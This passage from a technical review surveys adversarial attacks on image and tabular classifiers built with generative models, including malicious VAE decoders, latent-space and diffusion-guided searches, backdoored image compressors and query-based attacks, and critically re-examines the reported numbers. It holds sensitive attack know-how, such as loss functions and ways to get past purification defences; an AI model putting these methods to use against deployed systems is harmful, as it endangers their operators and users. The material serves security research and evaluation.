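Wang and colleagues tested only on images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after an ordinary VAE reconstructed them. Without this filter, some mistakes caused by the VAE's blur would have counted as successful attacks. The filter also means that the results apply only to images that the VAE reproduces fairly well. They don't report how many images they discarded, many of which the classifier would mislabel even with an ordinary decoder.

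The distortion figures are harder to interpret. Dividing an L2 distance by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and √3072 is 55.4. The malicious decoder's mean L2 distortion of 4.80 therefore corresponds to a change of 0.087 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 22 of the 255 brightness steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack's mean of 0.158 corresponds to less than one step. The table gives the means for attacks with full access to the classifier. The malicious decoder's figures come from the setting with a hidden encoder and are almost the same when the encoder is known.

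| Attack | MNIST, L2 | Steps per value | CIFAR-10, L2 | Steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious decoder | 3.93 | 36 | 4.80 | 22 |
| AdvGAN | 2.21 | 20 | 1.84 | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.91 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| Fast gradient sign | 7.45 | 68 | 16.60 | 76 |

On CIFAR-10, the malicious decoder's distortion is 2.6 times as large as AdvGAN's, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The largest change to any value in an image is at least as big as the root-mean-square change, so a CIFAR-10 image with average distortion from the malicious decoder would exceed the L∞ limit of 16/255 set for many transfer attacks.

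It isn't entirely clear whether these distances are measured from the original input or from its reconstruction. Wang and colleagues define a perturbation as the difference from the original input, but the caption to their sample images refers to perturbations added to the reconstructed examples. Two of their other results suggest that they measured from the original. Better calibration reduced the distortion on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to a lower decoding error. Raising κ, which normally makes Carlini–Wagner perturbations larger, didn't increase the malicious decoder's distortion. Both results make sense if most of the distance is ordinary reconstruction error rather than adversarial change.

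In that case, the importance of the 4.80 depends on the system under attack. If the system already contained a VAE, its classifier always received blurred images, and a person comparing the attack decoder's output with an ordinary VAE's reconstruction might notice very little. If the attacker added the VAE, the whole difference, including the blur, would be new. Wang and colleagues don't report the ordinary VAE's L2 error, which would show how much of the distance is blur. They acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 images are blurry, blame the VAE and suggest a sharper model such as a VAE-GAN.

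They also didn't ask people to label the images. They showed ten randomly chosen examples from each data set and judged that the attack slightly changed the content without changing its meaning. This is weak evidence for MNIST, where the average change is 36 brightness steps and a decoder can change a stroke's shape as easily as its shade.

The comparisons with other attacks also have problems. In untargeted attacks through a surrogate, the malicious decoder succeeded more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack and AdvGAN. But the Carlini–Wagner attack ran with κ = 0, so it searched for the smallest change that would mislead the surrogate, which left little margin for misleading a different classifier. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they also used κ = 0 for their own attack, but their decoder changes the image far more at that setting. They also ran AdvGAN without training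 its surrogate on the victim model's outputs. Xiao and colleagues had to repeat that training during the attack to reach high success rates.

The fast gradient sign attack appears to have been run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.3, the setting listed for MNIST, instead of the stated 0.1. The attack changes each value by at most ε, so its L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 can't exceed ε × √3072. That limit is 5.54 for ε = 0.1 and 16.628 for ε = 0.3, and the largest distortion reported is 16.627. At 0.1, the attack's distortion would have been close to the malicious decoder's, instead of about three and a half times as large. If the success rates come from the same run, they are also those of the stronger attack.

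The claim about speed needs a similar correction. Wang and colleagues report that their attack takes 0.0002 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.88 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and 77.5 seconds for Carlini–Wagner. They base their claim that the attack is 10,000 times faster than attacks that optimise each image on these times. But the fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, that takes roughly 20 times as many multiplications as one pass through the VAE, yet the reported time is 9,400 times as long. Xiao and colleagues also report far shorter times for the fast gradient sign method.

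Most of the 1.88 seconds is therefore probably software overhead, such as setting up the calculation again for each image. A malicious decoder is much faster than an attack with thousands of steps, and AdvGAN, which also needs only one pass, took 0.00185 seconds. But the exact ratios reflect the software more than the methods, and they too exclude training time.

The attack also has a practical weakness that is not reflected in the success rates. Because the malicious decoder attacks every image that passes through it, an operator who ran a few labelled test images through the whole system would see the accuracy collapse. With a targeted decoder, the classifier would assign almost every image to the same class.

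### Later attacks on encoders and decoders

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the malicious decoder or an extension to larger images or newer VAEs. The closest later work uses backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, so it avoids the problem of attacking everything at once.

*BAAAN* (2020) describes an autoencoder that reconstructs clean images normally but produces an image of the attacker's choice when the input has a coloured square in the top left corner. The attacker trains the encoder and decoder together. Unlike the malicious decoder, this attack requires somebody to add the square to the input. The output also doesn't have to be an adversarial example. If the attacker chooses a picture of a different object, a classifier that names that object is correct.

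A more closely related attack targets image compression, which can use the same encoder-decoder design. In *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained a compressor so that a faint trigger in the input produces a reconstruction that misleads a downstream model. They tested this on street scenes with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. The model classified 94.6% of car pixels as road, averaged over six compression quality levels. A version of the training loss designed for transfer raised this to 99.0%. The segmentation model in these tests had a different backbone, the part that extracts features, from the one used in training.

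In a test on portraits, the same approach reduced a face recognition model's accuracy from about 89% to 22%, or to 3% with the transfer loss. On clean images, the altered compressor performed about as well as the original, so an ordinary quality check wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

These results show that a hostile component can mislead a separate model through reconstructed images, even when the photographs are far larger than those in CIFAR-10. They don't confirm the 2019 results, though, because Yu and colleagues retrained only the encoder. They considered this more practical because users typically have access only to the decoder and the compressed file, which are both usually secured. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) makes a stricter version of this assumption, in which the attacker can't modify the victim's decoder and has to supply a valid compressed file that it can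 open. Researchers who study attacks through compression have thus tended to assume that an attacker can't reach the decoder, whereas Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could work through the decoder alone.

### VAE attacks on tabular data

Loan applications, medical records and network traffic logs usually come as tables, with numbers in some columns and categories in others. A perturbation budget works badly for such data. Programs often encode a category as a list with a single 1 in it, so changing the second of three categories to the first means changing (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0). Any change of category then has an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41, whether it is trivial or absurd. A person also can't tell at a glance whether an altered row still means the same thing, as they can with a picture. Researchers therefore ask whether the row is valid and looks like the rest of the data.

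Reddy, Vivek and colleagues (2023), in *Chaotic Variational Auto encoder-based Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied VAEs to five data sets from banking and network security. They trained a VAE on the training rows, passed the test rows through it and gave the reconstructions to a logistic regression and a decision tree. In some versions, they replaced the usual activation functions with wavelets, which are short wave-like functions. In the "chaotic" versions, the random noise in the codes came from the formula

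xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ),

whose values jump about unpredictably between 0 and 1.

They measure performance by averaging two rates, the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the classifier identifies. They call this average AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. On data about credit card defaults, the decision tree fell from 0.90 on the original rows to between 0.50 and 0.52 on the reconstructions. On one set of network intrusion data, the logistic regression fell from 0.975 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The results were similar in what they call a poisoning attack, where they trained the classifiers on reconstructed rows and tested them on clean ones.

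The method that produced these large drops is not adversarial. The VAE is trained with only the usual reconstruction and KL terms, without the classifier, and nothing limits how far a reconstructed row may be from the original. A simpler explanation for the drops is that the VAEs lost information the classifiers needed. Reddy and colleagues compressed rows of up to 88 features into codes of at most eight numbers. If a VAE returned the same average row for every input, any classifier would give the same answer every time, and the score would be exactly 0.5.

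An attack that controlled the classifier would make it wrong more often than chance, pushing the score well below 0.5. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 95% with full access, which would correspond to a score near zero. The lowest score in Reddy and colleagues' study is about 0.45. Wang and colleagues also excluded images that an ordinary VAE's reconstruction had already spoiled, whereas spoiled reconstructions probably account for the entire effect in Reddy and colleagues' study. The chaotic noise didn't help much, and the wavelet version with ordinary noise did best in most comparisons.

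*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on tabular data that uses a VAE. "On-manifold" refers to the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs are supposed to lie. The VAE turns each category into a short vector of learned numbers, combines these vectors with the numerical columns and compresses the whole row into a code of 8 or 16 numbers. During training, a small classifier attached to the codes helps keep the classes apart. The decoder always returns one of the permitted categories for each categorical column.

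Unlike a malicious decoder, this VAE doesn't change during the attack. The attacker encodes a row as z and looks for a small shift δ in the code that minimises

λ · max( Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ + κ , 0 ) + ‖δ‖₂².

The first part is an untargeted version of the same logit margin, where y is the true label. The second part keeps the shift small. The search takes up to 300 gradient steps per row and needs the classifier's gradients.

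He and colleagues tested the attack on six data sets and three types of classifier. They counted a row as an outlier if its code lay unusually far from the codes of the training data, using a test that should flag about 5% of ordinary rows. The table compares their results for a standard neural network with those of projected gradient descent applied directly to the row.

| Data set | Direct attack: success | Direct attack: outliers | Latent attack: success | Latent attack: outliers |
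|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover types | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

The VAE made the most difference on the phishing and forest data, which have many categorical columns and where the direct attack produced only outliers. On the digits and the electricity prices, which are almost entirely numerical, the direct attack already stayed within the normal range. On the German credit data, the latent attack failed almost completely. That data set has only 1,000 rows, and the VAE reconstructed 74% of its categories correctly. An attacker who uses a VAE needs enough data to train a good one.

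Searching the latent space isn't enough to keep adversarial rows from being outliers. When He and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent in the same latent space on the income data, 79.4% of the results were outliers, slightly more than for the direct attack. The penalty on ‖δ‖₂² seems to matter as much as the VAE.

The outlier test favours the latent attack, however, because it measures distance among the VAE's own codes, and the attack is designed to keep the shift in those codes small. A detector that examined the columns directly, or used a different model, might find more of the altered rows, but He and colleagues didn't try one. They also gave the direct attacks a large budget of ε = 0.5. A smaller one would probably have produced fewer outliers, but also fewer successful attacks.

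Their summary measure multiplies the success rate by the share of rows that aren't outliers. This gives the proportion of attacks that both succeed and go unnoticed only if an attack's success is unrelated to whether its row is an outlier. For example, if half the attacks succeed and half the rows are outliers, the product is 25%, but the true proportion would be zero if all the successful rows were outliers.

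A latent attack also has little control over which columns it changes. On the income data, it changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 columns. He and colleagues tried to reduce this number by penalizing changes to the decoded row. The strongest penalty lowered the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the attack still changed about 4.6 columns. This lack of control could rule out many realistic attacks, since a loan applicant may be able to misstate their income but not their age.

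Other researchers keep altered rows plausible with explicit rules instead of a generative model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a method called CaFA that takes some rules from how the features were built and finds others by searching the data for relations between columns. CaFA alters a row with projected gradient descent adapted to tables. A solver then checks the altered row and, if it breaks any rules, adjusts some of its features until it complies.

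*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows why such rules are needed. An attack without constraints produced values as high as 247,739 in the encoded entries for a US-style "State" column, where each row should contain a single 1. Constraints made the rows follow the logic of the table and added little to the running time.

A VAE can learn that certain combinations of age, occupation and income are rare, even though no rule forbids them. But a decoder that predicts each number separately can easily produce a total that differs slightly from the sum of its parts, an error that an explicit rule can prevent. He and colleagues didn't check their decoded rows against such rules, so their low outlier rates don't show that the rows would pass a bank's ordinary validation checks.

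## Searching the latent space of an unmodified generative model

The attack that He and colleagues used on tabular data left the VAE's weights alone and searched its codes. Latent-space attacks of this kind work with any generative model that has a decoder or generator D, which turns a code z into an image. The attacker keeps D fixed and looks for a code that minimises

L_adv( f(D(z)) ) + λ · penalty(z).

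L_adv is an adversarial loss for the classifier f, as in the earlier attacks. The penalty keeps the image natural or close to an original. At each step, the attacker backpropagates through f and D to find how to change each entry of the code. Training a malicious decoder uses much the same gradients but changes the weights of D instead of the code.

A latent search has to be run again for each image, whereas a malicious decoder, once trained, produces each adversarial example in a single pass. But the search needs no training run, because the attacker can download a public generative model and use it unmodified. It also leaves the victim's system unchanged, so inspecting that system's decoder would not reveal the attack.

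The search can only reach images that the decoder D can produce. Stable Diffusion's VAE represents a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 values, with a code of 4,096 numbers. A code that small can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of pixel noise, so the search misses many of the perturbations that a gradient attack on pixels would find.

### Adversarial examples without an original

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that people can recognise and for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label people would give. This includes ordinary adversarial examples and images unlike any in the test set. For example, an attacker might put up a newly made stop sign with a different font and size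 instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

They used a GAN whose generator takes a class label y as well as a random code, so that it can draw, say, a 3 on request. An auxiliary classifier c, trained with the GAN, checks that the image shows the requested class. To make the victim read the image as class t, the attacker starts from a random code z⁰ with m entries and minimises

−log f(t | D(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σⱼ max(|zⱼ − zⱼ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | D(z, y)).

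Here f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the probabilities that the victim and auxiliary classifiers assign to classes t and y, respectively. The left-hand term moves the victim's prediction towards t. The middle term keeps the code near its random starting point, since otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same image. The right-hand term keeps the auxiliary classifier's prediction at y.

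Such codes exist because small changes to many entries of a code add up, as small changes to many pixels do. If the victim's score is roughly linear in the code, moving each of the m entries by ε in the right direction changes the score in proportion to ε · m.

Song and colleagues tested the latent search on two certified defences for MNIST. For most images, these defences mathematically guarantee that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 won't alter the classifier's answer. Attacks that stay within that limit can succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one defence and 5.8% against the other. The latent search succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The guarantees still hold because they only cover images close to a given original.

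The search also succeeded in 85.2% of attempts against an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. The best published attack with a perturbation budget had succeeded in 10.4%, even though it was untargeted and the latent search had to reach a chosen class. Against other adversarially trained networks, the search succeeded in 84.2% of attempts on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on photographs of faces.

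These images transferred poorly. A network with the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' but ordinary training correctly labelled 95.1% of the images that misled theirs. Adding an optimised perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel to the generated images lowered this to 78.3%. Much of the transfer therefore came from the perturbation, which the latent search was meant to replace.

### When the true label changes

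An unrestricted example is generated from scratch, so there is no original image to supply its true label, and the generator may not have produced what the attacker requested. If the attacker requests a 1 but both the classifier and a person read the result as a 7, the classifier is right.

Song and colleagues therefore paid people to label the images and took the majority vote as the true label. Five workers judged each image and could mark it as unclear or belonging to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was correct 99.6% of the time.

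Using human labels lowered the reported success rates in the tests against certified defences. The classifier's answer differed from the requested label for every image, so an automatic count would have reported 100% success. The reported rates of 86.6% and 88.8% are the shares of images that people gave the requested label. For the digit 1, the shares were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The search favours images that the classifier doesn't classify as a 1, so it can succeed by producing an image that isn't a 1. The auxiliary classifier is meant to prevent this, but it is also a neural network and can make mistakes.

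A generated image can keep its true label and still look fake. When workers saw a generated digit beside a genuine one, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one defence and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Projected gradient descent, with a budget large enough to succeed about as often, produced more conspicuous digits, which workers identified 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

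Human labelling is slow and expensive, and it works better for digits than for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which are dog breeds. Most later work on unrestricted examples relies on automatic measures of image quality, on which a clear picture of the wrong object can score well.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

An attacker who could search only among natural images of one class would avoid the label problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele studied this case in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They assumed that natural images lie on a data manifold and showed that ordinary adversarial examples leave it, an idea that several detectors rely on. They also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. In their experiments, they knew the manifold exactly for synthetic images but had to approximate it for handwritten characters, clothing and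 faces.

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of all natural pictures of shoes. About 2% of the shoe pictures in a random test set will then be mislabelled, but an attacker who can search through all such pictures will look for the ones the classifier gets wrong. On this view, training on these examples should improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and Stutz and colleagues report that it did. Robustness to off-manifold perturbations is a separate property, which a classifier can have or lack whatever its accuracy.

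The argument depends on how well the generative model represents the manifold. A decoder returns an image for any code, even one far from the code of any natural image, so a latent search can still produce examples off the manifold, as it did with He and colleagues' income records.

### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, applied the search to photographs, using the VAE from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attacker encodes a photograph x as z₀ and adjusts the code over 150 gradient steps against a surrogate classifier f. With y as the true label, the attack minimises

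−average over t of CE( f(t(D(z))), y ) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ max(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0), where x′ = D(z).

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, so the attack maximizes it. Each t is a random resize and crop of the decoded image. The VAE produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, but most of the classifiers expect 224 by 224, and a perturbation that works at one size may fail after resizing. The attack therefore averages the loss over four random versions at every step.

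The right-hand term replaces a strict perturbation budget. For each of the n pixel values, it measures how far the change exceeds ε = 16/255, then takes the average. A pixel attack can clip every value back inside the budget, but in a latent-space search the clipped image might not correspond to any latent code.

Every ten steps, the attack also slightly blurs the accumulated change z − z₀ by replacing each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. This removes small artefacts that build up during the search.

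Shaar and colleagues used three surrogate models to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on nine classifiers, four of them vision transformers or hybrids. They also tested whether the attack survived DiffPure, a purification method that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation. The table compares the attack with the best of seven others in each test. The last column is calculated from the reported image quality.

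| Surrogate | Average success | Best other attack | Success after DiffPure | Best other attack | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% | 35.5% | 20/255 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 73.1% | 44.8% | 20/255 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 88.1% | 41.4% | 29/255 |

The averages include the surrogate, on which the attack always succeeded. Excluding it lowers the ResNet-50 average slightly, to 88.7%. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, the attack's whole advantage comes from the transformers. It reached 71.3% on ViT-B/16, compared with 49.5% for the best competitor, but at least one older method did better on each of the other convolutional networks.

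Some of these errors would have occurred without an attack. When Shaar and colleagues encoded and decoded the photographs without changing the codes, the classifiers mislabelled 10.2% of them. The VAE probably didn't cause most of these mistakes, since a similar set of classifiers in another 2026 study mislabelled 10.6% of untouched photographs. Stable Diffusion's VAE therefore seems to preserve the information classifiers use, unlike the small VAEs that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The weakest attack in the comparison still succeeded on about 16% of images after purification, so the DiffPure figures presumably include ordinary errors too.

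### How large the changes are

Shaar and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square change is

255 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

The average image from Latent Transfer Attack exceeds its nominal budget of 16/255. An image that stayed within that budget at every pixel would have a PSNR of at least 24.05. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the PSNR is 22.26, which corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel change of about 19.7/255. With VGG-16, the PSNR is 18.75, which corresponds to a change of 29.4/255, far over the budget.

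The penalty is too weak to keep the search within the budget. Shaar and colleagues set λ to 10, so if every value in an image exceeded the budget by 20/255, the penalty would be 10 × 20/255, or about 0.8. Lowering the probability of the true label from 1% to 0.1% raises the cross-entropy by 2.3, which more than offsets that penalty. The average success rate also stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal budget ε rose from 4/255 to 32/255. A limit that constrained the attack would have made it weaker at 4/255.

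Part of the change is harmless reconstruction error, since encoding and decoding alone gave a PSNR of 25.98, or a root-mean-square change of about 13/255. If the adversarial change is unrelated to this error, the squares of the two changes add up to the square of the total, which leaves about 15/255 for the attack. An attack limited to 16/255 at any point would have to change almost every value by nearly the full amount to reach that average. The six competing methods that change pixels directly had total changes of about 10/255 to 15/255.

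Latent Transfer Attack could therefore change the image more than these methods could, so its lead can't be due entirely to the latent space. The lead is largest with VGG-16, where the change to the image is also by far the largest. Shaar and colleagues suggest that the success rate is high because VGG-16 learns features that other classifiers share, but they didn't run the pixel attacks with an equally large perturbation.

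The same difficulty affects the paper's explanation for why the attack survives purification. The decoder turns changes in the code into smooth, broad variations in the image. In a sample of 100 images, Latent Transfer Attack concentrated its changes in coarse structure more than any competing method did. A purifier trained to remove fine noise might leave such changes in place. But the attack also exceeded the 16/255 limit, and larger perturbations are harder to remove. DiffAttack, the only other attack in the comparison that exceeded the limit, came second against DiffPure for all three surrogates.

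Tests of the individual components don't settle whether smooth changes transfer better. In a version without random resizing or the penalty, blurring the code reduced average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. But it also reduced the root-mean-square change from about 26/255 to 18/255, which may explain the lower success.

People can see the changes. Eight participants viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean photographs original, compared with 57.0% of images from DiffAttack, 19.2% from GI-FGSM and 19.0% from Latent Transfer Attack. GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, took half a second per image, while Latent Transfer Attack took 38 seconds.

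With eight people and 50 images per method, these percentages are approximate, but the gap between 19% and 91.5% is too large to be due to chance. It also undermines the claim that the search keeps perturbations aligned with the manifold of natural images. The participants didn't say what the images showed, so the study doesn't test whether the images kept their true labels. Most probably did, since each started as a real photograph and kept its general structure.

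### Steering a diffusion model

A VAE produces an image in one pass, while a diffusion model takes many denoising steps, and an attacker can intervene at each of them. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, begin with random noise and ask the model for an image of class y. After each step, they move the partly denoised image x towards a class t that they want the classifier to report:

x ← x + σ² · s · ∇ₓ log f(t | x).

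The gradient shows which change would most increase the classifier's probability for t. The number s sets the strength of the attack, and σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. The remaining denoising steps can blend each small change into the picture. Ordinary diffusion models can use the same formula to generate a requested class. Here the model is given one class to generate, while the classifier's gradient pulls the image towards t.

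A classifier gets little information from an image that is still mostly noise, so these changes have little effect early in generation. AdvDiff therefore also examines the finished image, adjusts the initial noise in the direction that would have made t more likely, and generates the image again.

AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50 and 92.4% of the time against an adversarially trained one. After DiffPure, it succeeded on 41.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation attacks. An untargeted version reached 75.2% after DiffPure, but its image quality was lower. The targeted version transferred poorly to other models, with success rates of 20.5% on ResNet-152 and 17.8% on ViT-B.

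In these rates, an attack counts as a success whenever the classifier disagrees with the requested label. Song and colleagues would have scored 100% by the same rule. Dai and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that it affects GANs more, since they often generate images of the target class itself. They support this with two automatic measures, precision (roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of the variety among real images that the generated ones cover). Attacking through BigGAN, a GAN, lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and raised recall from 0.21 to 0.35, which they take as a sign of changed labels. The changes for AdvDiff were much smaller, with precision going from 0.94 to 0.90 and recall from 0.73 to 0.75.

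This suggests that AdvDiff disturbs its model less. But neither measure checks whether an image matches its requested label, so the share of AdvDiff images that do is unknown.

DiffAttack starts from an existing photograph, so the image's true label is less likely to change. The attack runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy code from which the model can regenerate the photograph. It reverses only a few steps, so the code still contains most of the picture. It then changes the code so that the regenerated image misleads a surrogate classifier. It also disrupts the generative model's attention to the words that describe the object, while trying to preserve the layout of the scene.

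### IDATA

Reversing more denoising steps gives the attacker more freedom but takes more memory. To compute how the code affects the final image, the attacker has to backpropagate through every step, which normally means storing every step's intermediate results. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing them by making each step exactly reversible.

They run two copies of the code, a and b, and update each with the help of the other. In simplified form, a step is

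a′ = a + F(b), then b′ = b + F(a′).

Anyone who has a′ and b′ can recover b = b′ − F(a′), and then a = a′ − F(b), even if F is a neural network with no inverse. The attack can therefore recompute earlier results as it backpropagates instead of storing them. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, and memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

IDATA also splits the code into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform, changes only the coarse one and recombines them. Its loss includes LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two images look.

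Pan and colleagues used four surrogates and tested the images made with each on ten other classifiers. IDATA's average success rate was 62.7% with ResNet-50, 43.0% with Inception v3, 65.0% with the transformer Swin-B and 56.6% with Mixer-B, a network without convolutions or attention. It beat the next best attack by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Its images also looked closer to the originals, especially compared with those from ACA, the strongest competitor for two of the surrogates, whose LPIPS distance was almost three times as large.

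They claim that limiting the attack to coarse changes improves transfer, but in their own results the reversible attack's average fell from 67.3% without the limit to 65.0% with it. The limit did make the changes less visible, reducing the LPIPS distance from 0.159 to 0.138.

In the purification test, each attack used Mixer-B's own gradients, and DiffPure then purified the images. Purification lowered IDATA's success rate from 96.4% to 89.6%, DiffAttack's from 83.1% to 69.2%, and that of PI-FGSM, a pixel attack, from 100% to 58.5%. The best competitor, DiffAdvMAP, still succeeded on 86.5% of the purified images, about three points below IDATA. None of these attacks used the purifier's gradients or otherwise adapted to it, so they are weaker than the attacks a purifier would face from someone who knew about it.

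Published comparisons of these attacks disagree considerably. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues found that DiffAttack misled MobileNet v2 on 77.1% of images and ViT-B on 51.2%. Shaar and colleagues reported 51.5% and 29.4% for the same pairs of models. The two groups used different sets of photographs and may have used different settings. The gap is much larger than IDATA's lead over its competitors, so ranking attacks by combining results from different studies would be risky.

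### Querying the victim during generation

An attacker who can submit images to the victim model and see its output probabilities doesn't need a surrogate model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses those probabilities to estimate the gradient that AdvDiff computes directly. AdvFlow earlier did something similar with a normalizing flow, but it kept the final image within a perturbation budget.

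Let S(z) be the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the most likely wrong class when it sees the image decoded from z. The attacker adds small random changes u₁, …, u_q to the code, queries the victim each time and computes

ĝ = (1 / qη) Σₖ ( S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z) ) · uₖ,

where η sets the size of the changes. A change that makes the wrong class more likely adds its own direction to the estimate, and one that makes it less likely adds the opposite direction. The attacker then moves every entry of the code by a fixed amount according to the sign of ĝ.

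As in DiffAttack, the attacker first runs the denoising process backwards from a real photograph, here for the last five of 20 steps. The attacker then alters the code six times, once before denoising restarts and once after each of the five steps. This takes at most 360 queries per image if each alteration uses 60 queries, and at most 720 if each uses 120.

Chen and colleagues tested six ways of using the queries on 11 classifiers, which labelled 89.4% of the clean photographs correctly on average. The method above lowered their accuracy to 21.3% with up to 360 queries and to 12.1% with up to 720. The strongest transfer attack tested, APA-GC, lowered it to 17.7%. SimBA, which tries one entry of the code at a time, lowered it only to 70.8% even with 720 queries. The code has thousands of entries, so a rough estimate for all of them is more useful than an exact answer for a few.

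The comparison with transfer attacks is uneven, because APA-GC makes no queries to the victim. An attacker who can make queries needs relatively few, though, since many query attacks on pixels need thousands per image. The attacker also needs to see the victim's probabilities. Chen and colleagues adapted an attack that uses only the victim's final label, and it left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 45.2% after 7,200 queries, because the extra queries moved the images so close to the decision boundary that many returned to the correct class when saved in an ordinary image format.

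Adversarial training gave little protection. Four adversarially trained classifiers fell from 83.2% accuracy to 9.6% with 720 queries, though all four are older Inception networks. Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for small pixel changes, and this attack sets no limit on the change to the final image.

A stronger version of the attack also changes the diffusion model's instructions. At each step, it uses one extra query to find the victim classifier's most likely wrong class, then adds that class to the instructions. This lowered average accuracy across the 11 classifiers to 6.1%. It also raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 59.6 to 67.4, compared with 57.8 for clean photographs. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set.

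Chen and colleagues warn that this version can introduce features of the wrong class, so some of its successes may be images whose true label has changed. Their alternative searches for a slight change to the model's original instructions, but needs about twice as many queries. With 60 queries per alteration, it lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised the FID by less than one point. But the FID describes a whole set of images and ignores their labels, so it could stay almost the same even if a few wolves had turned into convincing huskies.

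## Where the attack sits in a machine learning pipeline

Where an attack enters the system determines what the attacker needs and what a defender can check. Suppose a factory uses a camera to inspect metal parts, similar to an example from Wang and colleagues. An encoder in the camera compresses each photograph into a latent code, which the factory's network carries to a server. On the server, a decoder rebuilds the image, a preprocessing step resizes it and rescales its pixel values, and a classifier labels the part as cracked or sound. An attacker who wants cracked parts to pass inspection could interfere at several of these stages, or earlier, while the factory is training the classifier.

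| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs to prepare | Queries | How long it lasts | What the defender can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished input | One image, or the object in front of the camera | The classifier, a surrogate, or the classifier's answers | Often, to find the image or train a surrogate | One input | The input and any record of queries |
| Added component | Software that handles every image | The classifier or a surrogate | None once installed | Until someone removes it | Images before and after the component |
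| Replaced decoder | The decoder's weights | The classifier or a surrogate, and pairs of images and codes | None once installed | Until someone restores the decoder | The weights, the codes and the decoded images |
| Codes in transit | The channel that carries the codes | A shift computed in advance | None once computed | As long as the attacker holds the channel | The codes and the decoded images |
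| Training data | The training images | The labels and a stand-in classifier | None | As long as the classifier is in use | The training set and the finished classifier |

### Inputs from outside

An outside user has the least access. Many online services accept images from anybody, so an attacker can make an adversarial example elsewhere, for example by latent-space search, and submit the file. In the factory, an outsider might only be able to change the part itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that use physical objects: printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. Such changes have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In the factory, they would also have to survive compression.

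*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers partly by whether they can alter training data, training labels, test data, the model or its source code, or send queries to the model. An outside user controls test data, and the taxonomy calls altering that data an evasion attack.

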